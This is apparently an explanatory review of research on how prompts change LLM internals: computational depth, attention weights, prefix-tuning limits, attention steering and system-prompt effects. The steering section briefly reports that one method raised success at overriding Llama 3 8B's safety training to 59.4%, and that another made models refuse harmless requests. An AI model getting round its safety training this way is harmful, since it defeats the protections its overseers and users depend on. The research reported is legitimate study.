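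To find out whether harder questions reach further up the stack, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

*d* = Σ *l* · *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ

In this formula *l* is the number of a layer and *e*ₗ is how much skipping that layer affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. The researchers used 20 math problems at each level of difficulty and 20 factual questions for each number of hops. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops, which they took as evidence that models process everything with a fixed amount of computation and do not break a hard problem into parts that they solve in successive layers.

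That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the two-hop experiments and with the ordered calculations in DeepSeek V3. Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it could miss a chain of steps that the model completes at the position where it answers, which is where Brauer and colleagues found DeepSeek V3's calculations. A network could also take several steps in order within its first half and still switch to refinement at the usual place.

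Training seems able to change how much depth a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and these used more layers for the later steps of a calculation. They used even more when they were trained to predict only the answers and not the text of the questions. Further training of an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce the same effect, which makes it less likely that a few hundred words of instructions could.

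### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used these methods to calculate numbers they could compare between models. They studied Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, in sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, they also tested a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If reasoning models think more deeply at each token, these versions should have a greater effective depth.

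The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and AIME24 (a mathematics contest for strong high-school students). Hu and colleagues located the end of the feature-building layers in three ways. The first was to find the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive. The other two used the logit lens to find the layer where the distance between the provisional and final predictions (the KL divergence) falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

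The ranges below cover all the versions and tasks at each size:

| Model size | Layers | By cosine similarity | By distance to final prediction | By overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16–20 | 1–24 | 23–24 |
| 7B | 28 | 11–20 | 23–25 | 24–26 |
| 14B | 48 | 26–32 | 39–42 | 44–45 |
| 32B | 64 | 42–46 | 55–60 | 58–61 |

Measured by cosine similarity, the 32B models build features for about two thirds of their layers, regardless of training or task. The versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output show no increase. Hu and colleagues attribute the better results of such models to longer written reasoning rather than more computation per token.

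The effect of difficulty is less consistent than their summary suggests. In the 14B models, the boundary comes three to five layers later on the mathematics tasks than on HellaSwag by the cosine measure. But it comes no later on AIME24 than on the far easier GSM8K, so the difference may come from the kind of text rather than its difficulty. In the 32B models, the boundary comes slightly earlier on mathematics by both lens measures.

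The measures also give different estimates of how much spare depth there is. A third of the network might be available for further work if the 32B models stop building features at layer 42, but almost none if they stop at layer 60. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and show "some instability", especially the two based on the logit lens. In one case, the 1.5B reasoning version reached the halfway point at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME24. The layer 1 result does not mean that the model solved the mathematics problems in a single layer.

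Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes and training across a range of tasks, but they didn't vary the prompt. Neither harder problems nor training in long reasoning consistently made the models use otherwise unused layers. This makes it less plausible that an instruction could, but doesn't rule it out.

### Tokens that settle late

A single depth figure for a task can hide large differences between tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of guessing and then refining, in which early layers favour tokens that are common in any text and later layers replace them with ones that suit the context. When the answer to a factual question is several tokens long, the first token takes more layers than the rest. In the answer "Charles Darwin", for example, "Darwin" should need fewer layers once "Charles" is in place.

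Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, built a measure on such differences, called the deep-thinking ratio. For each token that the model generates, they use the logit lens to get a provisional prediction from every layer. They compare it with the final prediction by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that happens in roughly the last 15% of the layers:

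deep-thinking ratio = tokens that settle at layer ⌈0.85 · *L*⌉ or later / all generated tokens

In gpt-oss-120B, which has *L* = 36 layers, a token has to settle at layer 31 or later to qualify. Words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while tokens that follow an equals sign or state the answer tend to settle late.

Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of reasoning models on three mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 answers per question. They sorted the answers into five groups by their ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between ratio and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test. Longer answers were usually less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594 between length and accuracy.

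These correlations are less impressive than they look. Averages over five groups hide most of the variation between individual answers, so they tend to correlate much more strongly than individual answers do. The result also depends on the measure of distance between predictions. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation on one contest from 0.869 to −0.698.

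The ratio is also a share of all tokens, so padding lowers it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B answered a geometry problem correctly in 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0%, and incorrectly in 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer therefore contained more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850, compared with about 700), but they made up a smaller share of a long and confused text.

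The measure can still help choose between answers. From 48 attempts at each problem, Chen and colleagues kept the half with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens and took a majority vote. On one contest, this gave 94.7% accuracy with gpt-oss-120B, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the computation. The method selects among the model's answers without making any of them deeper, and the experiments don't establish that a higher ratio causes a better answer.

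Late-settling tokens are compatible with the finding that models stop building features around two thirds of the way through their layers. That boundary is an average, and individual tokens can vary around it. A token can also settle late even if the model builds no new features late on. Suppose that by layer 42 a 64-layer network has everything it needs to choose between "12" and "13", but "13" takes a clear lead only at layer 58. The layers in between would only have strengthened "13" relative to "12", yet the token would still count as a deep-thinking token.

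Csordás and colleagues found this kind of late adjustment, which affects the current prediction but adds little that other layers use. Hu and colleagues' lens measures, which resemble the one behind the deep-thinking ratio, also put the boundary in the 32B models at layer 55 or later. The sharper disagreement is between cosine similarity and the logit lens, and the term "deep thinking" overstates what the lens detects.

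In one comparison, Chen and colleagues changed only the prompt. The gpt-oss models accept a reasoning level of low, medium or high in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. On a mathematics contest and the science questions, higher levels made gpt-oss-120B more accurate but lowered its deep-thinking ratio.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a higher level shifts computation from depth to length, with the model writing more steps and each token then needing less revision in the late layers. They also point out that longer answers increase the ratio's denominator, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between modes. The number of late-settling tokens could rise even as their share falls. A user's own instruction to think deeply might have a different effect, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to its three levels, and Chen and colleagues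 kept the rest of their prompt wording fixed and neutral.

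## How a prompt changes attention weights

A prompt changes what a transformer's attention heads collect. It can't add layers to an ordinary transformer, and there is no good evidence that it brings idle ones into use. The common explanation that the right wording makes the model "weight" the important tokens is partly true, but the arithmetic of attention limits how a prompt can change the weights, and a larger weight doesn't always lead to a better answer.

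An attention head scores how well each available token's key matches the current position's query, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(*s*ᵣ)

Here *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, *d* is the dimension of these vectors and *a*ⱼ is the attention weight on token *j*. The sum runs over all available tokens.

Suppose a head at the end of the question about The Origin of Species has only two tokens to draw on, "Origin" with a score of 2 and "Species" with a score of 1. Now put one instruction token, "Carefully", in front of the question, and let its score also be 2:

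| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight without the instruction | Weight with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Origin" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| "Species" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| "Carefully" | 2 | 7.39 | – | 0.42 |

The instruction takes 42% of the weight, and the two content tokens each lose 42% of what they had. "Origin" still gets 2.72 times as much weight as "Species", because the instruction affects their weights only by making the total larger. The head's output changes to match:

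new output = 0.58 · old output + 0.42 · *v*

where *v* is the value vector of "Carefully". The instruction has mixed in something of its own and diluted the rest, but it hasn't directed the head towards "Origin".

The ratio is guaranteed to stay the same only in the first layer, where each query and key is computed from its own token's embedding, which the instruction can't alter. By the second layer, the vectors at "Origin", "Species" and the question mark may all contain some of *v*, in different amounts, so the instruction can change their queries and keys. If the score for "Origin" falls from 2 to 1 and the score for "Species" rises from 1 to 2, "Species" now gets the larger weight.

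### The prefix theorem

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, turned this arithmetic into a theorem. They studied prefix-tuning, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors that are inserted before the text at every layer. Such a prefix can reproduce any vectors that a written prompt would put there, and many that no words could produce. Any limit on prefixes therefore applies to written prompts too.

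The theorem assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that the content's vectors enter the layer unchanged. Under these conditions, no prefix can change how a head divides its attention among the content tokens. It can only scale down all their weights by the same factor and push the head's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the content. A longer prefix can combine more such directions, up to one per vector, although trained prefixes don't seem to use all of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the pattern in the first layer of Meta's LLaMA.

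The researchers then trained very small transformers to find out how much this matters. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After they retrained all its weights on descending order, it got 85% of those problems right. When they instead trained a prefix for descending order, it got none right, because the head kept attending to the smallest numbers first.

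Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. Another one-layer model learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of just one vector could select the right task, with accuracies between 90% and 98%.

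Prefixes could also combine skills. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks had not been trained to sort numbers and then add one to each, but with a prefix it did so correctly 93% of the time. Its accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each number occurs. The prefix did not fail because it was too small, since a smaller model learned to count with 92% accuracy when the researchers trained as many parameters in its feed-forward blocks as the prefix had.

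These are toy problems, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large models. In an earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than retraining the weights, but they changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the April 2024 version. In a large model, the skills a prompt can select and combine may cover most of what a user wants. For example, a model that has learned to check arithmetic could do so when asked, which is consistent with the theorem.

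### What happens in deeper layers

The theorem covers one layer at a time. For two layers, Petrov and colleagues worked out how a prefix in the first changes the scores in the second, in a simplified network with only attention. The score that position *i* gives position *j* becomes proportional to a sum of four terms:

αᵢαⱼ · μᵀ*H*μ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) · *t*ᵢᵀ*H*μ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) · μᵀ*H**t*ⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) · *t*ᵢᵀ*H**t*ⱼ

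Here *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the first layer's outputs without the prefix, and μ is the prefix's value vector. αᵢ and αⱼ are the weights that the two positions give the prefix, and *H* combines the second layer's learned query and key matrices. The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term compares the prefix with the content at *j*, so it can raise the score of a token that matches the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to find dates, a head in the second layer could give "1859" more weight relative to its neighbours. The prefix can't change *H*, which determines how well two tokens match.

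Other researchers have since argued that the one-layer result has little bearing on large models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trained prefixes for two models with 7 and 3 billion parameters and examined attention in the final layer. After they left out the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights, the pattern over the real text still clearly differed from the pattern without a prefix. They showed this for only one example from each of two datasets, but it is what we would expect from the two-layer formula. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise restates the theorem as applying to a single layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above.

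Wang and colleagues think the bigger problem with prefixes is that they share a fixed amount of attention weight with the input. In the example above, ten instruction tokens with a score of 2 would take 88% of the weight and leave 12% for the question. A long prefix can leave too little weight for the input, and a short one has little effect on a long input. When the researchers lengthened the prefix from 16 to 64 vectors, the similarity between the model's activations and those of the original model fell from 0.88 to 0.80, where 1 means identical patterns. A long prompt doesn't always take most of the weight from the question, because a trained head can give irrelevant tokens very low scores.

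Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved related results for a single prompt, made of ordinary tokens, that is used for a whole set of questions. A prompt much shorter than the task probably won't help a transformer that can't already solve the task. A prompt much longer than the task will probably make the transformer give the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. The supporting experiments are small, and chat assistants in daily use cope with long system prompts, so the results are a poor guide to how long a particular prompt should be.

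Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without analysing attention. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned from its training data and updates them based on the text it receives. A prompt is evidence about which task to perform. This evidence can be enough for some tasks, but others require changing the model's weights.

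### Before or after the question

Suppose a user wants the dates from a long document. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the instruction "find the dates" can affect the keys at each date only if it comes before the document. If it comes after, it can still change the queries at the positions that follow, and the model may look for dates among vectors that it computed without information about the task.

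Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, found this kind of change in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They compared the keys of the same words in a passage when the question in the prompt was relevant and when it was irrelevant. In some heads, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. The shifts were largest in the middle and late layers and small in the early ones, which fits the theorem's account of the first layer.

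This doesn't settle which order is better. Petrov and colleagues point out that their theorem may not cover written instructions placed after the question, since their deeper vectors can depend on the question, and that such instructions might be more expressive. The available experiments favour putting instructions first. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, trained vectors worked better in front of both the input and the output than between them. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) told two models to refuse certain kinds of harmful request, and both did better when the instructions came before the request.

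In long conversations, it helps to repeat the instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor built conversations of five turns, with five instructions to follow. When the instructions appeared only at the start, the models' accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation. When they appeared again at every turn, it fell by about 5%. One reason could be that each copy adds to the instructions' share of the weight. In the small example, a second "Carefully" with the same score would raise the instruction's total from 0.42 to 0.59. The copies are also closer to the text the model is about to write. (Repeating the whole question is a different technique with its own experiments, which a later section covers.)

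Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found models use information at the beginning and end of a long context better than information in the middle, a U-shaped pattern.

### Capitals and headings

People often put the most important rules in a structured prompt in capitals. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether capitals change attention in nine language models, two of them reasoning models. They changed only the letter case and measured the average attention weight on the part of the text that contained the answer.

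Capitals attracted more attention in all seven ordinary models. In Qwen2.5-7B, writing the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised the attention weight on the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating case ("wRoNg") raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy by up to 13.96 points. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling draws attention but makes the words harder for the model to interpret. In the reasoning models, neither attention nor accuracy changed much.

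These experiments are consistent with the prefix theorem, because capitals usually give the model different tokens with different embeddings, so attention scores can change even in the first layer. But the gains in accuracy overstate what capitals can do for a user, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which words to capitalise, which gave the model a hint about the answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still capitalise an instruction or a fact that seems relevant, but this experiment didn't test that.

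There is less evidence about headings. Title case, in which every word starts with a capital, had little effect in Qwen2.5-7B, usually shifting attention by less than 0.4 points, but the researchers didn't test headings on a line of their own. Setting instructions apart from the rest of a prompt doesn't guarantee them much attention either. In an example from Venkateswaran and Contractor, Qwen2.5-7B received a clearly marked list of instructions, one of which was not to discuss investments. The model gave the list little attention and discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum.

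### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even if none of the available tokens is useful. Trained models tend to put the spare weight on the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. A token like this is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across the layers and 83% in one layer.

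*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it receives no information from them.

According to one account, sinks let a head do almost nothing. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that gives it 90% of the weight adds very little to the residual stream. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that supports this view, and also cites a recent analysis for the claim that sinks carry information about the text as a whole and influence what the model writes. Either way, the weights don't rank words by how much they matter, since the beginning-of-text marker would come first in many heads. Models can also break down completely when their software discards the first few tokens.

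### Changing the weights directly

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on wording. In attention steering, they change the scores or weights while the model runs, so that chosen tokens get a larger share. Several methods do this in different ways:

- PASTA, the oldest of them, sharply reduces the weight on everything outside the chosen tokens, in selected heads only. Choosing the heads can take thousands of trial runs.
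- SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor, works in every head. If the chosen tokens have less than a target share of the weight, usually 10%, it adds log(target share / current share) to their scores.
- InstABoost adds a fixed number *B* to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer, which multiplies their exp(score) by e^*B*. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, developed it and compared it with the other two.
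- SEKA, from Li and colleagues, changes the keys before the model calculates any scores. It adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with about one second for PASTA.

In the small example, tripling exp(score) for "Carefully" would raise its weight from 0.42 to 0.69. The weights of "Origin" and "Species" would fall to 0.23 and 0.08, but the ratio between them would stay the same within that layer.

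Steering often makes models follow instructions more closely. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that software can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". On average, the unmodified models followed every instruction in 43% of the prompts. PASTA raised this to 44% and SpotLight to 51%.

Guardieiro and colleagues used a wider range of tasks with one model, Llama 3 8B. The figures are the percentage of responses that succeeded:

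| Task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Overriding safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering questions correctly | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

The large gains are in manner and compliance. On question answering, which comes closest to a test of reasoning, no method did better than the instruction alone. The small declines for PASTA and SpotLight are within the margin of error of about seven points.

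SpotLight did improve question answering when Venkateswaran and Contractor used it to steer attention towards relevant facts instead of the instruction. They tested it on HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs and only two contain the facts needed to answer it. The average share of exactly correct answers rose from 50% to 55%. As with the capitals, somebody already knew which words mattered. Extra weight can help when it goes to information that the answer depends on, but a general instruction to think deeply contains no such information.

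Too much steering makes responses worse. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to define art in a sad tone. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a sad answer about art. At 40%, it wrote only about its deep sadness and didn't mention art. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests, and under PASTA, two of the models refused all the harmless ones too.

### Whether attention weights show importance

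People often explain a model's output with a picture of its attention weights, in which the words with the most weight are darkest. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a prediction, because very different weights can produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another set of weights doesn't make the learned ones meaningless.

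Petrov and colleagues side with the sceptics who doubt that attention weights alone can explain a model's behaviour. Their prefixes changed which task a model performed by shifting the output of its attention layer, while the relative weights on the content stayed the same. A plot of those weights would have looked the same whether the model was about to sort the numbers in ascending or descending order. Attention sinks pose the opposite problem, because a token can have a very large weight and contribute almost nothing. A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight multiplied by its value vector, and later layers can amplify the result or make little use of it.

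This is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's more moderate position. In steering experiments, changing the weights changes the model's behaviour, so attention clearly can affect what a model writes. A weight by itself is weaker evidence, because it shows where a head collected information but not what that information was or whether the model used it.

In a standard implementation, an attention head does the same number of operations for a token whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.9, because it calculates a score for every available token and multiplies every value vector by its weight. Moving weight from one token to another changes the mixture of value vectors that the head passes on, but may not improve the answer. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering attention helped models keep to a required format or topic, but saw no improvement when the instruction was to be helpful or supportive.

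## How a prompt changes which computation the model runs

A prompt can lead the same layers to carry out a different procedure by changing the mixture of information that attention passes on. Experiments on open models show that prompts often change more than the choice of a few words near the output, which is all that an instruction such as "You are a pirate" might seem to affect. A different computation isn't necessarily a better one.

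### Twenty system prompts in 17 models

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how far the effects of short instructions extend into a network. They gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts and with no system prompt. The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions.

To compare the runs, they used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). At any layer, the vectors of a query's tokens resemble one another to different degrees, and CKA compares this pattern of resemblances with and without the system prompt. It is 1 if the pattern is the same, even if the whole set of vectors has rotated or grown by a common factor, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common:

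CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here *X* and *Y* are tables of activations without and with the system prompt, with one row per token. The researchers first subtract each table's average row from all its rows. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Usama and Chang averaged the score over the 100 queries and counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. They call the share of altered layers "penetration". These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

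| Type of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

A fifth group, safety instructions, altered about as few layers as the minimal prompts.

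In 14 of the 17 models, system prompts caused changes that reached well into the middle layers, usually in continuous bands. In the other three, all small, the changes were more or less confined to a few layers at the ends of the network, as would be expected if prompts only affected the choice of words. The extent varied greatly between models of similar size. Personas altered 81.5% of the layers in Llama 3.1 70B and 33.0% in Qwen2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers.

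The length of the prompts didn't explain these differences. The persona of a Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter altered 61.2% of the layers, while that of a kindergarten teacher who explains things simply altered 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that the change is larger when the requested style is further from the model's usual one.

They also tested whether the altered layers affect a model's output. With a system prompt in place, they replaced the activations of the five most altered layers with those from the run without the prompt, then did the same for the five least altered layers. They used ten requests for Python code and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing activations in the most altered layers changed this share more than replacing them in the least altered layers. In the three largest models, the share changed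 by more than 0.42 for the most altered layers and by less than 0.03 for the least altered.

The test's design partly explains this result. Activations in the least altered layers already resemble those of the unprompted run, so replacing them should have little effect on the output. But the patching shows that the changes in the other layers do affect it, at least for requests for code.

Models whose layers changed more also gave more varied answers. The rank correlation between a model's penetration and the variety of its answers was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both put the 17 models in the same order. Usama and Chang measured variety by how little wording the answers under different prompts had in common. Without the format prompts, which change the wording almost by definition, the correlation was 0.65. A wrong answer in verse counts as a large change on this measure, and the study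 didn't score the answers for correctness. (A later section covers what personas do to accuracy.)

### What the measure misses

Structured prompts such as Maharshi's are much longer than these. The persona prompts, for example, averaged about 14 tokens. None of the 20 prompts asked the model to check its work or reason in stages. A contemplation prompt prescribes an unusual style, so it might alter many layers, as the Shakespearean actor prompt did, but Usama and Chang's results don't establish this.

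The percentages also depend on where the researchers draw the line. OLMo-2-7B, the most affected model, has 68.8% altered layers with a threshold of 0.95, but 54.5% with 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99. To justify 0.95, Usama and Chang compared activations under identical prompts and got an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They write that the threshold lies about 300 standard deviations below this average. Their own figures give about 16:

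(0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 15.7

Sixteen is still far too many for chance variation, so the error doesn't undermine the finding that some prompts alter many layers.

A more serious limitation is that CKA misses some changes. Small changes barely register, because the score falls with the square of the change. The calculation also subtracts the average row, so adding the same vector to every token's activations doesn't change the score. For example, a prompt could shift every position by the same amount in a "write code" direction, and CKA would still be exactly 1.

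This may help explain another of Usama and Chang's results. They trained linear probes to identify which of the five groups a prompt came from, based on how it changed the activations. The probes were right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time in every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode the type of prompt in every layer but restructure their computation in only some. However, a layer they count as unaltered may still compute something different.

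### Vectors that select a task

Given "hot – cold, big – small, fast –", a model will probably continue with "slow", although nothing in the text names the task. In 2023 Roee Hendel and colleagues found that a model compresses examples like these into a "task vector" that represents their shared rule. When they added this vector to the model's activations for a new input without any examples, the model behaved much as if it had seen the examples.

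That year Eric Todd and colleagues found similar vectors, which they called function vectors, by tracing which attention heads cause a model to perform the task. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) summarise both studies in *Learning without training* and note that function vectors also work in contexts unlike the original examples and do more than shift the output towards words with related meanings. In the antonym example, a fixed push from "hot" towards "cold" wouldn't turn "big" into "small", so the vector must trigger an operation that later layers apply to whatever word is there.

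A function vector can trigger a procedure that the model has learned, but it doesn't contain the procedure. The same is true of the one-vector prefixes in Petrov and colleagues' toy model.

How much a prompt can teach beyond that is disputed. One study that Dherin and colleagues cite replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and performance barely fell. This suggests that the examples mainly indicate which known task to do. Later work found that larger models begin to learn from switched labels. An instruction to think deeply could call up a learned procedure, perhaps writing out the reasoning. The section on chain-of-thought prompting describes an internal trigger for doing so.

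### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin and colleagues at Google Research proved that a transformer layer with a prompt in its context gives the same output as it would without the prompt if its feed-forward weights were slightly different.

Take a single layer and the last token of a question. Let *a* be what attention delivers at that token without the prompt, and *a*′ what it delivers with it. The feed-forward block begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights, *W*. In the simplest version of the theorem, which leaves out the step that adds each layer's input to its output, we can delete the prompt and get the same result by adding the following to *W*:

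Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

This works because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², so multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*). Therefore (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* equals *Wa*′, which is what the block would have computed with the prompt.

For example, suppose *W*, *a* and *a*′ are single numbers, with *W* = 3, *a* = 2 and *a*′ = 4. With the prompt, the block computes 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives Δ*W* = 3 × 2 × 2 / 4 = 3, so without the prompt but with Δ*W* added to *W*, the block also computes (3 + 3) × 2 = 12.

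Δ*W* is a rank-one matrix, which means it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, Δ*W* may change all 16 million weights, but just 8,000 numbers determine those changes. The formula works only if *a* isn't zero. Δ*W* is the smallest of the changes to *W* that would work.

In a full transformer, each layer needs its own Δ*W*. It also needs the vector *a*′ − *a* added to its output, because the residual stream carries attention's contribution past the feed-forward block. Dherin and colleagues point out that this extra vector resembles a task vector.

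The theorem establishes only a mathematical equivalence. The model's weights don't change, and the software never calculates Δ*W*. Because the matrix depends on the token, the equivalent weights differ from one position to the next, so a prompt doesn't amount to one fixed, retrained model. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

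Dherin and colleagues tested whether the change is useful by training a ten-layer transformer on linear regression, in which the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The calculation with the prompt and the calculation with altered weights agreed to within about a millionth. The weight changes implied by the prompt also reduced the error in a similar way to ordinary training on the same examples and pointed in similar directions, so in this setting the context had much the same effect as training.

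But linear regression is very different from answering open-ended questions in English. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which extends the theorem, leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

### One passage, three tasks

The weight-change theorem doesn't identify the procedure a language model switches to. Researchers at Anthropic got closer to this by giving Claude models the same text with different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later:

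lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ · norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the activation, and *W*ᵤ converts a vector into scores for the vocabulary. The matrix *J* estimates how a small change in *h* affects the last layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. Without *J*, the formula is the logit lens.

The LessWrong post mentioned earlier describes a failed attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues worked with far more capable models. Besides reading the lens, in many experiments they swapped one word's vector for another's and checked whether the answer changed.

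In one of these experiments, the researchers showed a model a passage broken into lines of similar length. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at still more positions and the model answered "F", for "forty-six".

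They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65" and "F" became "S", but the model kept breaking its lines in the same place. The model evidently used line length in all three tasks, but only the two questions made it use the length in the form that the lens detects. The results were similar across 11 passages.

In this case the wording changed which internal route the information took. The questions that caused this change asked for a specific quantity, the length of a line. An instruction to think carefully about the passage doesn't specify a quantity, and the experiment doesn't show what effect it would have.

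### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

In all these examples, the prompt changes the model's answer as well as its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) kept the answer the same. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, Lindsey told them to write the sentence without thinking about the word.

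To detect the word, Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. The cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence showed how strongly the model represented aquariums.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network. In older models, some of the representation remained in the last layer, as if the model were about to output the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to the normal level by that layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text.

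Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly instructing it to. But the effect was strong at some tokens and weak at others with no obvious pattern, and most models represented the word more than usual even when told not to think about it. Lindsey warns that the model may be using much the same mechanism as when it prepares to talk about a subject, and that controlling a representation in this way may not require awareness of it.

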